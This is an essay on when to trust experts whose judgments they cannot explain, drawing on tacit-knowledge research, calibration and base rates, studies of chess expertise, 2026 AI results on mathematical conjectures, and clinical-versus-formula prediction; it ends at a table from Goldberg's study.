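# When to Defer to Experts Who Cannot Explain Their Judgment

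## What it means to defer to a judgment the expert cannot explain

An expert can be more confident in a judgment than the reasons she gives for it would justify. Suppose a researcher with twenty years in her field reads a colleague's plan for a one-year project and says it will fail. When the colleague asks why, she mentions the small dataset, then admits that plenty of good projects have succeeded with smaller ones. She tries one or two other explanations and drops them, but still puts the chance of failure at 90%.

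Her judgment is unexplained in the sense that the reasons she states do not support her confidence in it. Her colleague must still decide whether to act on it. He can drop the project and give up a year's work because of someone else's feeling, or he can ignore her and risk wasting whatever she has learned in twenty years. Patients, managers and funders face the same choice whenever they depend on a specialist who gives no argument, or gives one they cannot check.

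### Knowing more than one can say

The best reason for taking the researcher seriously is that people do know things they cannot explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for knowledge that guides a person's actions or judgments but that they cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started with cycling. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still cycle well. Polanyi thought that much expert judgment works the same way. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside what it looks like in a patient. An everyday example is recognizing a face we cannot fully describe. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and even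 then the picture served only as one clue among others.

Polanyi's explanation is that a person attends to a whole, such as a face or a ball in flight, while relying on many details without attending to them. The person can use the details this way only while attending to the whole. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. An expert who inspects the details in order to report them is therefore no longer using them in the way that produced the judgment.

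Polanyi also cited experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect a shock when those syllables appeared, yet they picked out the wrong syllables when questioned. So a person can make a good judgment and explain it badly. But the experimenters could tell that the subjects had learned something only because they knew which syllables came before a shock. Without that knowledge, an observer would have seen only that the subjects were nervous and explained it wrongly.

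"Cannot say" also covers different situations. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, adopts a distinction from the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg. Knowledge is tacit in the weak sense if the person who has it cannot state it but an observer could, and in the strong sense if nobody could. Cycling is tacit at least in the weak sense, since Polanyi gave a rule that a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by calculating this, though a robot might.

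The sociologist Harry Collins drew the line elsewhere. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he counted as tacit those things that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulae or diagrams. This definition includes knowledge that scientists could put into words but have not. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what bodies can do, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among people who share a practice, as when a master baker judges whether a loaf is good enough to sell. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if somebody made the effort. Replying to reviewers of that book in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins wrote that the relational kind is tacit "for no deep reason" and that,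 until someone spells it out, it looks and feels just like the others.

That last point is the awkward one for the researcher's colleague, because he cannot tell from her silence which kind of knowledge she has, or whether she has any.

In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all learned something from personal contact. Some of them, for instance, copied a short electrical lead from an existing machine without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this hardly counts as knowledge, since nobody involved seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection matters in practice because a scientist who copied the short lead can build a working laser without being able to judge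 when a design will fail, so that success gives no ground for trusting the same scientist's hunch about a design with a different lead.

### Four reasons for an expert's silence

The researcher may be unable to put her knowledge into words. She may have watched forty projects from start to finish, and this plan may look to her like the ones that went badly, much as a face looks familiar. Collins found a small example among physicists who had to grease a thread for an experiment. One of them could tell from the band of grease left on a crystal that the amount was slightly too small, but could describe the right amount no more exactly than by saying there was "a feel for what's enough".

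Or perhaps nobody has taken the time to draw out the explanation. An expert often does not realise what the listener needs to hear, and the listener does not know what to ask, which Collins calls mismatched salience. The physicists he studied at Glasgow University had been pumping air out of their apparatus for about two and a half hours before every measurement. A visitor from Moscow State University cut that time in half, because a rougher vacuum is good enough for trial runs. This was easy to explain, but it came out only when the two sides worked in the same room. In the researcher's case, an afternoon of questions might turn up an ordinary reason.

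She may also be withholding her reasons. Perhaps she has seen a confidential report of a similar failure, or doubts a team member's competence and would rather not say so. Collins lists tricks of the trade that their owners prefer to keep secret, as well as details that journals have no room to print. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) notes that, in Collins's scheme, such secrets are tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships. The researcher could therefore give her reason to a different listener later.

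Finally, she may have no good reasons. She may dislike the method, remember one painful failure too vividly, or be repeating what everyone in her department says. The 2025 post *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists signs people can use to notice that they are relying on a borrowed conclusion, or on an old one of their own that they have stopped examining. One is that they cannot easily recall the arguments for it, or think of an observation that would change their mind. The researcher shows this sign, but so would someone with real tacit knowledge.

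A conclusion that an expert takes from someone else can still be well founded. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes an oncologist who has not seen a patient's scans but tells him that he has pancreatic cancer. A competent colleague reviewed the scans and gave her the diagnosis without the details. The diagnosis is correct and there are good reasons for it, but only the colleague knows them. Lackey concludes that the oncologist should not have asserted the diagnosis flatly, because an expert who does so ought to be able to answer questions. One can accept that as a rule of conduct for doctors and still think that the patient would be unwise to ignore the diagnosis.

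### Deferring, being persuaded and taking a clue

Deference means adopting another person's judgment, wholly or in part, because it is theirs and not because of reasons one has checked. Woodard gives a similar definition in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*: A defers to B on a question if A takes up some attitude towards it because B holds that attitude. The attitude can be belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or a degree of confidence. Woodard distinguishes this from practical deference, in which people go along with a decision without coming to believe that it was right, as voters do when they accept an election result.

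Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story in which someone defers in action but perhaps not in belief. The philosopher Bocheński, then a trainee pilot, had carefully worked out a long-distance route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called it nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his own plane and took off without answering. Bocheński eventually followed, but the story leaves open whether he also came to believe that his own route was worse.

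Persuasion differs from deference. If the researcher shows her colleague that his dataset holds 200 cases and that the effect he is after would need 2,000, and he checks the arithmetic, he expects the failure because of the arithmetic. We can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if she announced next week, without explanation, that she had changed her mind. A colleague she had persuaded could keep his view because he would still have the arithmetic, while one who had deferred to her would have lost his only reason for it.

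He might instead treat her opinion as one piece of evidence among others. Lackey's example is the jury, which hears expert witnesses from both sides and weighs their testimony against everything else in the trial. Suppose the colleague initially thought failure was 60% likely. If he deferred fully, he would adopt her estimate of 90%. If he treated her verdict as evidence, he would weigh it with the rest of what he knows, and after a successful pilot study he might reasonably finish at 50%, further from her view than where he started. Partial deference lies between these two approaches, and the line between it and treating her opinion as evidence is not sharp. Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's word should ever replace one's own reasons entirely or should always be weighed with them.

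The physicists in Glasgow went a long way towards full deference. They wanted to measure the "quality factor" of sapphire, which expresses how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, and no Western laboratory had come close. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then the Moscow experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow group came away sure that the Russian results were right. They spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left with them, and never got a high value. When they told him, he looked in his notebooks and said that this piece was not as good as he had claimed. They went on trusting him, and in June 1999, after another week of work with him, they got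 the high reading.

The group's leader told Collins that Checkhov would predict that a certain change to the apparatus would make the reading worse, the group would make the change, and the reading would get worse. They could not check his main claim, but over a week at the bench they watched him get smaller ones right. They also knew that errors in this measurement nearly always push the value down, because a crystal can accidentally lose energy in many ways but gain it in very few. Still, this is one case, and it ended well. Until June 1999, a group that trusted a mistaken expert could have told the same story.

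### Calibration, discrimination, base rates and likelihood ratios

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments that turn out right. If the researcher makes 100 judgments at 80% confidence and about 80 prove right, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 prove right, she is overconfident, and if 95 do, she is underconfident. Chance typically shifts the count by about four either way in a set of 100. With only ten judgments, the difference between six right and eight right could be chance.

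Good calibration is not enough, as Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates with a fictional family doctor. Her patients come in with sore backs and stomach complaints, and nearly all of them get better without treatment. She gradually stops examining them and tells everyone that it is nothing. She is right 99.9% of the time, but over her career she misses cancer in two or three patients. Alexander remarks that a rock with her advice written on it could replace her.

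Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, one of whom is seriously ill, and tells each of them with 99.9% confidence that they are well. Her calibration is perfect, because 99.9% of her reassurances are correct. But she lacks discrimination, the ability to give different answers to cases that turn out differently. A second doctor sees the same patients and sends 20 for tests, including the ill one. Her 19 false alarms mean she is right about only 981 patients, while the first doctor is right about 999. Still, only the second doctor is worth visiting, because her answers help identify who is ill.

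The reverse fault is less serious. Suppose the researcher gives a 95% chance of failure to every project that later fails and a 75% chance of failure to every project that later succeeds. Her estimates are much too high for the successful projects, but they separate the two groups completely, and anyone who notices the pattern can correct for it.

The first doctor's score looks impressive because only one in 1,000 of her patients is seriously ill. That figure is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all cases of the same kind. For the researcher, the base rate is the share of comparable projects that fail. If 90 in every 100 fail, someone who had never read the plan could have said 90% too.

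To find out what her verdict adds to the base rate, one needs its likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that she predicts failure for 80% of the projects that later fail and for 20% of those that later succeed. Her prediction of failure then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying the odds given by the base rate by this ratio gives the new odds:

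| Projects that fail, per 100 | Odds of failure before her verdict | Odds after it | Chance of failure after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 to 2 | 12 to 2 | 86% |
| 20 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 4 | 50% |

The same words from the same person leave the colleague nearly certain in one field and undecided in another.

The doctor who says "it's nothing" to every patient, sick or healthy, gives an opinion with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence. Alexander points out that it easily can. Someone who starts out 99.9% confident that nothing is wrong may consult several such experts and climb to 99.999%, believing that each has added evidence when all of them were only repeating the base rate.

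Someone deciding how far to rely on an unexplained judgment can first check whether the expert could have learned the skill at all, and then whether the expert does better than a simple rule. They can next look at the expert's past record, or test the expert if no record exists, and consider what the expert says when asked for reasons. They can say how much weight the judgment should carry only after these checks.

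## Check whether the expert could have learned the skill

We can dismiss some judgments without checking the expert's record, because nobody could have learned to make them. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of a fair coin. Someone may call several tosses correctly, but there is nothing to learn from a coin, so the run will end. Chess is at the other extreme, since players clearly do learn it. Official ratings measure how well they play, and psychologists have studied how they learn since the 1940s. Chess is therefore a good first example of what learning an intuition involves, before we turn to fields where nobody measures performance.

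### How chess players learn to see a good move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that masters quickly thought of a few very good moves. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that mediocre players often did not consider the best move.

William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in the 1970s by showing players a position for about five seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did much better than novices when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces stood on random squares, so they did not simply have better memories. Short-term memory holds roughly seven items. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* describes Simon and Chase's proposal that this limit is the same for everyone but that a master's items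 are larger. A master sees a king, a rook and three pawns as one item, a castled king, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Psychologists call such a group a chunk.

According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chase and Simon proposed that remembering positions helps players choose moves because they store some chunks together with the kinds of move that tend to work when those chunks appear. Seeing the chunk then brings the move to mind. They estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. Simon later generalized the idea, defining intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and that supplies the answer.

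This account also helps explain why experts have trouble giving reasons. Larrick and Feiler compare the process to learning to drive. A beginner follows spoken instructions one at a time, slowly and with effort. After enough repetition, the steps become automatic, and the driver can no longer break the skill into the steps she once recited.

An expert's judgment may involve more than recognition, though. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of just one plan, imagined carrying it out, and then used it, revised it or moved on to another. De Groot had seen chess players do much the same with a candidate move. So a judgment that sounds like a pure hunch may already have passed some testing that the expert does not mention.

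### Later corrections to the pattern account

De Groot's study was small, and critics have also objected to its statistics and its choice of players. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* reports that his grandmasters and his weaker experts considered about the same number of moves, but the grandmasters found better moves and found them sooner. The popular claim that a master considers two moves while everyone else considers twenty applies, at most, to comparisons with novices.

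The result with random boards also needed correcting. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several fields and found that experts keep some of their advantage even on shuffled material. This is harder to explain if experts remember a position because they grasp it as a whole. It fits the chunk theory better, since shuffling leaves a few familiar small groups by accident. But players recalled more chunks than short-term memory should hold, which was a problem for the chunk theory. *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* describes how psychologists responded by adding larger stored structures, called templates, which players retrieve from long-term memory.

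The skill still comes from exposure to a great many cases, which is what matters most for deference. Studies of fast and slow play are relevant because they show how well players do by recognition when they have no time to check. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) examined how long elite players took over each move in standard tournament games. Their fastest moves contained the fewest blunders, but players move fast when the move is easy, so this doesn't show that intuition is more reliable. Blunders on fast moves tended to be big, worth more than a pawn. Slow moves contained more blunders but smaller ones, possibly because players were spending their time on the hard positions. As the clock forced players to rely more on fast moves, they blundered more.

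Haste may hurt weaker players more. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) gave players at three skill levels both long-term strategic problems and short-term tactical ones, and asked for a quick choice, some alternatives and then a final choice. The less skilled players had more trouble with the tactical problems, especially under time pressure. When an expert gives an instant verdict on a difficult case, it is worth asking them to spend another hour on it.

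### Two conditions for a skilled intuition

If intuition is recognition, the expert must have had a chance to learn what to recognize. Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for this. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably connected with the outcome, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. The expert doesn't have to be able to name the cues, just as a small child can tell dogs from cats without knowing how.

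Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Klein had spent his studying firefighters, nurses and officers whose intuitions impressed him. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, so their shared conclusion carries more weight than either man's would have alone.

The conditions separate cases that look alike from outside. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a newborn with an infection probably shows some sign before the obvious symptoms. A share price is different, because if anything public predicted tomorrow's price, buyers would already have moved today's. A fire commander's bad feeling about a floor therefore deserves more trust than a trader's good feeling about a stock, even if the trader is more confident. Validity does not require certainty, though. In poker the right bet often loses, but a player can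 still learn to find good bets and make money over time.

Kahneman and Klein admit that it is often hard to tell in advance whether valid cues exist, which limits the first condition's usefulness as a check. They base their conclusion that long-range political events are unpredictable largely on Philip Tetlock's forecasting study, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers. But the experts might have done badly because they were looking at the wrong things. If their failure is the only evidence that there are no cues, checking the condition adds nothing to what we already knew from their record. Better evidence would be a direct reason to expect cues, as with the building, or to expect none, as with the share price.

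Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee skill either. Baseball scouts watch huge numbers of players and later learn how their careers turn out. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of how scouts still neglected important statistics and let a player's looks sway them. Kahneman and Klein maintain that good cues and good feedback will "eventually" produce skill in talented people, but the scouts' example suggests that this can take a long time.

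### Why confidence does not settle the matter

Kahneman and Klein say that an expert usually cannot tell which of her intuitions come from skill, because skilled intuitions and mental shortcuts both bring a single answer to mind. They give the puzzle of a bat and ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top universities such as MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although checking it takes a few seconds.

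On this view, people's confidence depends largely on whether their information is consistent. Five reports that repeat the same weak rumour are consistent, so they can make people confident even though the evidence is poor. Kahneman experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After the field tests and an interview, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and how he would perform in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless. He believed the figures, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

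An expert's confidence can still be informative. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. Meteorologists make a forecast every day, put a number on it and find out by the next day whether it rained. An expert who has had that kind of practice may mean something definite by 90%. The researcher who gives a colleague's project a 90% chance of failure has probably never had such practice.

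### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be fast and plentiful and still mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story by the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for recognizing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself, and the infections he caused seemed to confirm his diagnoses.

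The physician had long experience, clear outcomes and a perfect record, so he would have passed most of the obvious checks. Finding the problem would have required asking what happened to similar patients he had not examined.

Hogarth had used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, in which feedback is missing, poor or misleading, as opposed to a *kind* one, in which it is accurate and plentiful. The later article makes the idea more exact by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the one in which she applies what she has learned. Suppose a personnel manager selects staff with a test that has predicted performance only roughly. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, the environment is still kind, because the errors are random and the manager can learn over many hires how good the test is.

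The learning environment becomes wicked when the two settings differ systematically. The manager may hire only applicants who score above 10, and so never learn how the others would have performed. Perhaps the people she hires get the best mentors and would have done well whatever their score. Or the local university may have lowered its admission standards without her noticing, so this year's applicants are weaker than those she learned from. More hiring might not correct any of these mistakes, and it could easily make her more confident.

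The same thing could have happened to the researcher. If she has sat on committees that choose projects, the ones she voted down mostly never ran, so she cannot know how many would have worked. If her doubts about a project drive away its best student, it may fail for that reason. Before counting her twenty years of experience in her favour, her colleague should find out whether the projects she learned from went ahead regardless of her opinion.

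### The same expert may be skilled at one task and not at the next

So far the question has been about whole fields, and some fields do seem to produce more reliable experts than others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that two groups of psychologists had reached opposite views of experts because they had studied different ones. Those who admired experts had mostly looked at subjects like physics, where the material stays put. Those who found experts full of biases had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Kahneman and Klein give the professions in his review:

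| What the evidence showed | Professions |
|---|---|
| Experienced people did well | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Experienced people did poorly | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
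| It depended on the task | nurses, physicians, auditors |

Almost everyone in the middle row has to predict what people will do. Shanteau also found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was available and what they were judging stayed the same while they judged it.

The bottom row may be the most useful, because Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are the rule. They call this pattern *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard figures, such as money owed to a company, but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

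Sometimes a skill that experts can learn is so similar to one they can't that an outsider would hardly notice the difference. Larrick and Feiler say a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company's stock is worth, because a few known quantities largely determine the answer. Predicting how the price will change is harder to learn, because the price already reflects what other analysts know. They describe a similar pattern in American football. Teams can tell better college players from worse ones, and any team would do this far better than a group of novices, but none reliably chooses better than its equally skilled rivals. An investor who has heard an analyst explain a company's value brilliantly may well place unjustified trust in the analyst's price forecast.

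Even chess skill is partly specific to the openings a player knows. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes experiments in which Bilalić and colleagues gave players positions from openings they specialized in and from openings they did not play. In the unfamiliar openings, the players' performance dropped by about one standard deviation of skill, enough for a grandmaster to perform like a master, which is still strong. If unfamiliar openings reduce performance that much in an environment as regular as chess, a scientist who moves to a neighbouring subfield might lose more.

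Kahneman and Klein worry about slightly different cases. Klein thinks of the firefighter or doctor who does her usual job but meets an unfamiliar case, and he regards noticing that a case is odd as part of expertise. Kahneman thinks of professionals who know a great deal about a company, a patient or a conflict, get good feedback on short-term matters, and then use the same knowledge to predict the long term. The second problem seems harder for an outsider to catch, because the expert is well informed. It is encouraging when an expert declines to answer some questions. The weather forecasters and engineers Klein describes typically refuse questions outside their competence and can name someone better placed to answer.

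### What 3,388 chess players thought of themselves

Tournament chess is about as fair a test as one could design of whether good feedback teaches experts how good they are. Each player has an official Elo rating, which rises with good results, falls with bad ones, and accurately predicts the outcomes of games. Organizers print it beside the player's name. Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. The players were 5 to 88 years old and had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average.

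Young (2025) describes how the researchers recruited players through the US Chess Federation, a chess magazine and a training app. They asked players for their current rating and then for the rating that would reflect their true ability. Players also predicted their results in imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings. The researchers then compared the answers with official records. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

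Players generally knew their ratings but thought they were better than that, by 89 points on average. About 29% considered their rating accurate, 14% thought it too high, and the remaining 57% or so thought it too low. Under the usual Elo formula, a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half. A player who overestimates their strength by 89 points would therefore expect about 0.63 points per game against an equally rated opponent, or a little over six points in a ten-game match, when the true expectation is five.

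Improvement that had not yet shown up in their ratings probably doesn't explain most of these players' overconfidence. When Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. Young puts the figure at around 8%.

The lowest-rated chess players overestimated themselves most, while the top-rated ones were calibrated. That should reassure people who consult top-rated players, but most professions have no ratings to identify their best practitioners. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* quotes Heck's view that players in this setting have no reason to express too much confidence unless they are sincerely too optimistic. Kahneman could have had trouble finding out how his candidates for officer training turned out, but these players could see their own ratings.

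The survey measured only how good players thought they were and how they expected to do in matches, not how sure they were of a particular move. A player could overrate herself by 89 points and still know quite well which of her moves were sound. An earlier survey, Park and Santos-Pinto's *Overconfidence in tournaments* (2010), suggests that inflated forecasts can still contain real information. Poker and chess players predicted how they would do relative to the others in a tournament, and both groups were too optimistic. The poker players' forecasts were otherwise random guesses, but the chess players' were informed, so someone who knew about the bias could have adjusted them downward and used them.

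An expert who overrates herself may therefore still be worth hearing. But treating her opinion of her own skill as evidence of it would be a mistake, even when she has had every opportunity to find out how good she is.

### Mathematicians and the conjectures that fell in 2026

Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of reliable experts. Their colleagues can check a proof line by line, and the author's reputation doesn't excuse a gap. But mathematicians get this feedback only on proofs. They also have opinions about which unproved statements are true, and they may go their whole careers without learning whether those opinions are right. In 2026, AI systems suddenly answered several of these open questions.

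One of them concerned a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If one places *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Erdős found that points in a suitable grid give a number that grows only slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Nobody could prove it. The best known upper limit, from 1984, was of the order of *n* to the power 4/3, which left plenty of room for a better arrangement. But decades of looking had not turned one up, and most specialists expected Erdős to be right. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

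Opinion on the Jacobian conjecture was less settled. It dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Mathematicians published a string of proofs that turned out to be wrong, so a fair number must have thought the conjecture true, while others had doubts. By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that it is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that one can check the counterexample extremely quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force.

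The belief about multiplication was firmer. The method children learn at school takes about *n*² steps for two numbers of *n* digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method would take about *n* log *n*, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one that does. OpenAI later published an AI-generated method that needs very slightly fewer steps. In a note on it soon afterwards, in October 2026, Harvey wrote that people had widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) discusses this result among others.

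Nobody had proved Erdős's limit or the *n* log *n* bound. They seemed right largely because able people had tried to beat them and failed. Such failures are stronger evidence when the attempts are more varied. If a hundred mathematicians search with the same few techniques, their failures are closer to the evidence from one failed search than from a hundred.

These three cases don't show that mathematicians are usually wrong about open problems, though. We hear about them because the results were surprising. When a proof confirms what most specialists believed, people rarely cite it as evidence of good hunches. False conjectures may also be settled sooner than true ones, since a single counterexample can refute a statement about infinitely many cases. And any problem still open after eighty years is unusual, because the ones where a good hunch soon led to a proof are no longer open.

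OpenAI's own results were also a selected sample. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372. We can't work out how good mathematicians' hunches are from three famous upsets. We would need to know what mathematicians had expected on all 4,000 problems beforehand, and how each one came out. The upsets do show that a whole field of well-trained people can be confident about an open problem and wrong, so we have much more reason to trust a mathematician who says that a proof is correct than one who says that a conjecture is true.

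### Questions to put to any field

Someone who has to judge an expert in an unfamiliar field can start by asking what cues the expert might be using. The expert need not be able to list them, but somebody should be able to say what kind of cue could be available at the time of the judgment. In a research plan, plausible cues include the size of the dataset and the team's experience. But if most projects fail because a key person leaves halfway through, nobody could have seen that in the plan, and reading more plans would not teach anyone to predict it.

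Learning the skill also depends on how soon outcomes arrive and whether anyone can tell what they mean. A chess player learns the result the same day. An emergency physician, in Larrick and Feiler's example, sees how the patient is doing that evening but often not what happens in the following months, when other doctors' treatment also affects the outcome. The researcher waits a year for each project to finish, and may then find that its authors call it a success but everyone else has forgotten it.

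Then one can count the expert's cases. If the researcher has watched forty projects from start to finish, that is far fewer than the thousands of games a chess master has played. Forty might still be enough to learn a simple, strong cue, since a child can learn to recognize dogs without seeing thousands of them, but it is very unlikely to be enough for a subtle one. Variety also matters, because people stop improving when their cases no longer challenge them, and ten thousand hours of routine complaints will not prepare a doctor for a rare disease.

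Cases the expert has studied should count as well as those she has seen in person. Medical students learn from thousands of earlier patients before they treat any of their own, and a researcher can likewise study other people's failed projects. But the outsider has to ask whether anyone tested this shared knowledge, because experts can pass on an untested practice for centuries, as doctors did with bloodletting.

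Finally, does the case resemble the ones the expert learned from? Even how it is presented can matter. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from accurate lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking. An expert who has always judged projects by visiting the laboratory may be much worse at judging them from a ten-page plan.

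The colleague can ask the researcher which part of his plan worries her. If it is the schedule or the size of the team, her forty projects are relevant, and she may be seeing something he cannot. But if it is the method, and none of those projects used it, she may have had no chance to learn how to judge it. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a blaze in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. These firefighters have been to many fires, but they have had no chance to learn how that building will behave.

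## Compare the expert's judgment with a simple rule

An expert who has had every chance to learn may still add nothing to a simple formula. If projects with small datasets and new teams usually fail, the researcher's colleague can check for those two things himself, and her verdict helps him only if it is more accurate than that check. Psychologists have compared clinicians with formulas since the middle of the last century. The clinicians mostly did badly when they worked from test results and case files, and rather better when they saw the patient in person.

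### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, for outcomes like academic success, relapse and violence. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how both methods start from data about a person, such as test results, life history or an interviewer's ratings. The clinician thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues, while the formula always turns the same data into the same answer. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every study Meehl reviewed, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

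Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies in a meta-analysis published in 2000. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the clinician did better than the formula in no more than 5% of these studies. The two were roughly level in about half of the studies, and on average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. A formula costs almost nothing to use once somebody has written it, so paying a clinician who only matches it is an expensive way to get the same prediction.

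The formula need not be very good. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) defends formulas whose weights are not calculated from outcomes, including those that weight every factor equally. If we know whether each factor raises or lowers the prediction, the exact weights often matter little.

### Models that beat the psychologists they copied

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether a formula that imitates a clinician's judgments could be more accurate than the clinician. Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg scored both the clinicians and the formulas against the patients' actual diagnoses.

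For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the questionnaire's 11 scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses to set the weights, so they reflected only the psychologist's judgment. 25 of the 29 models matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied did. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

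| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds and subtracts five scales | 0.44 |

A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no relation at all.

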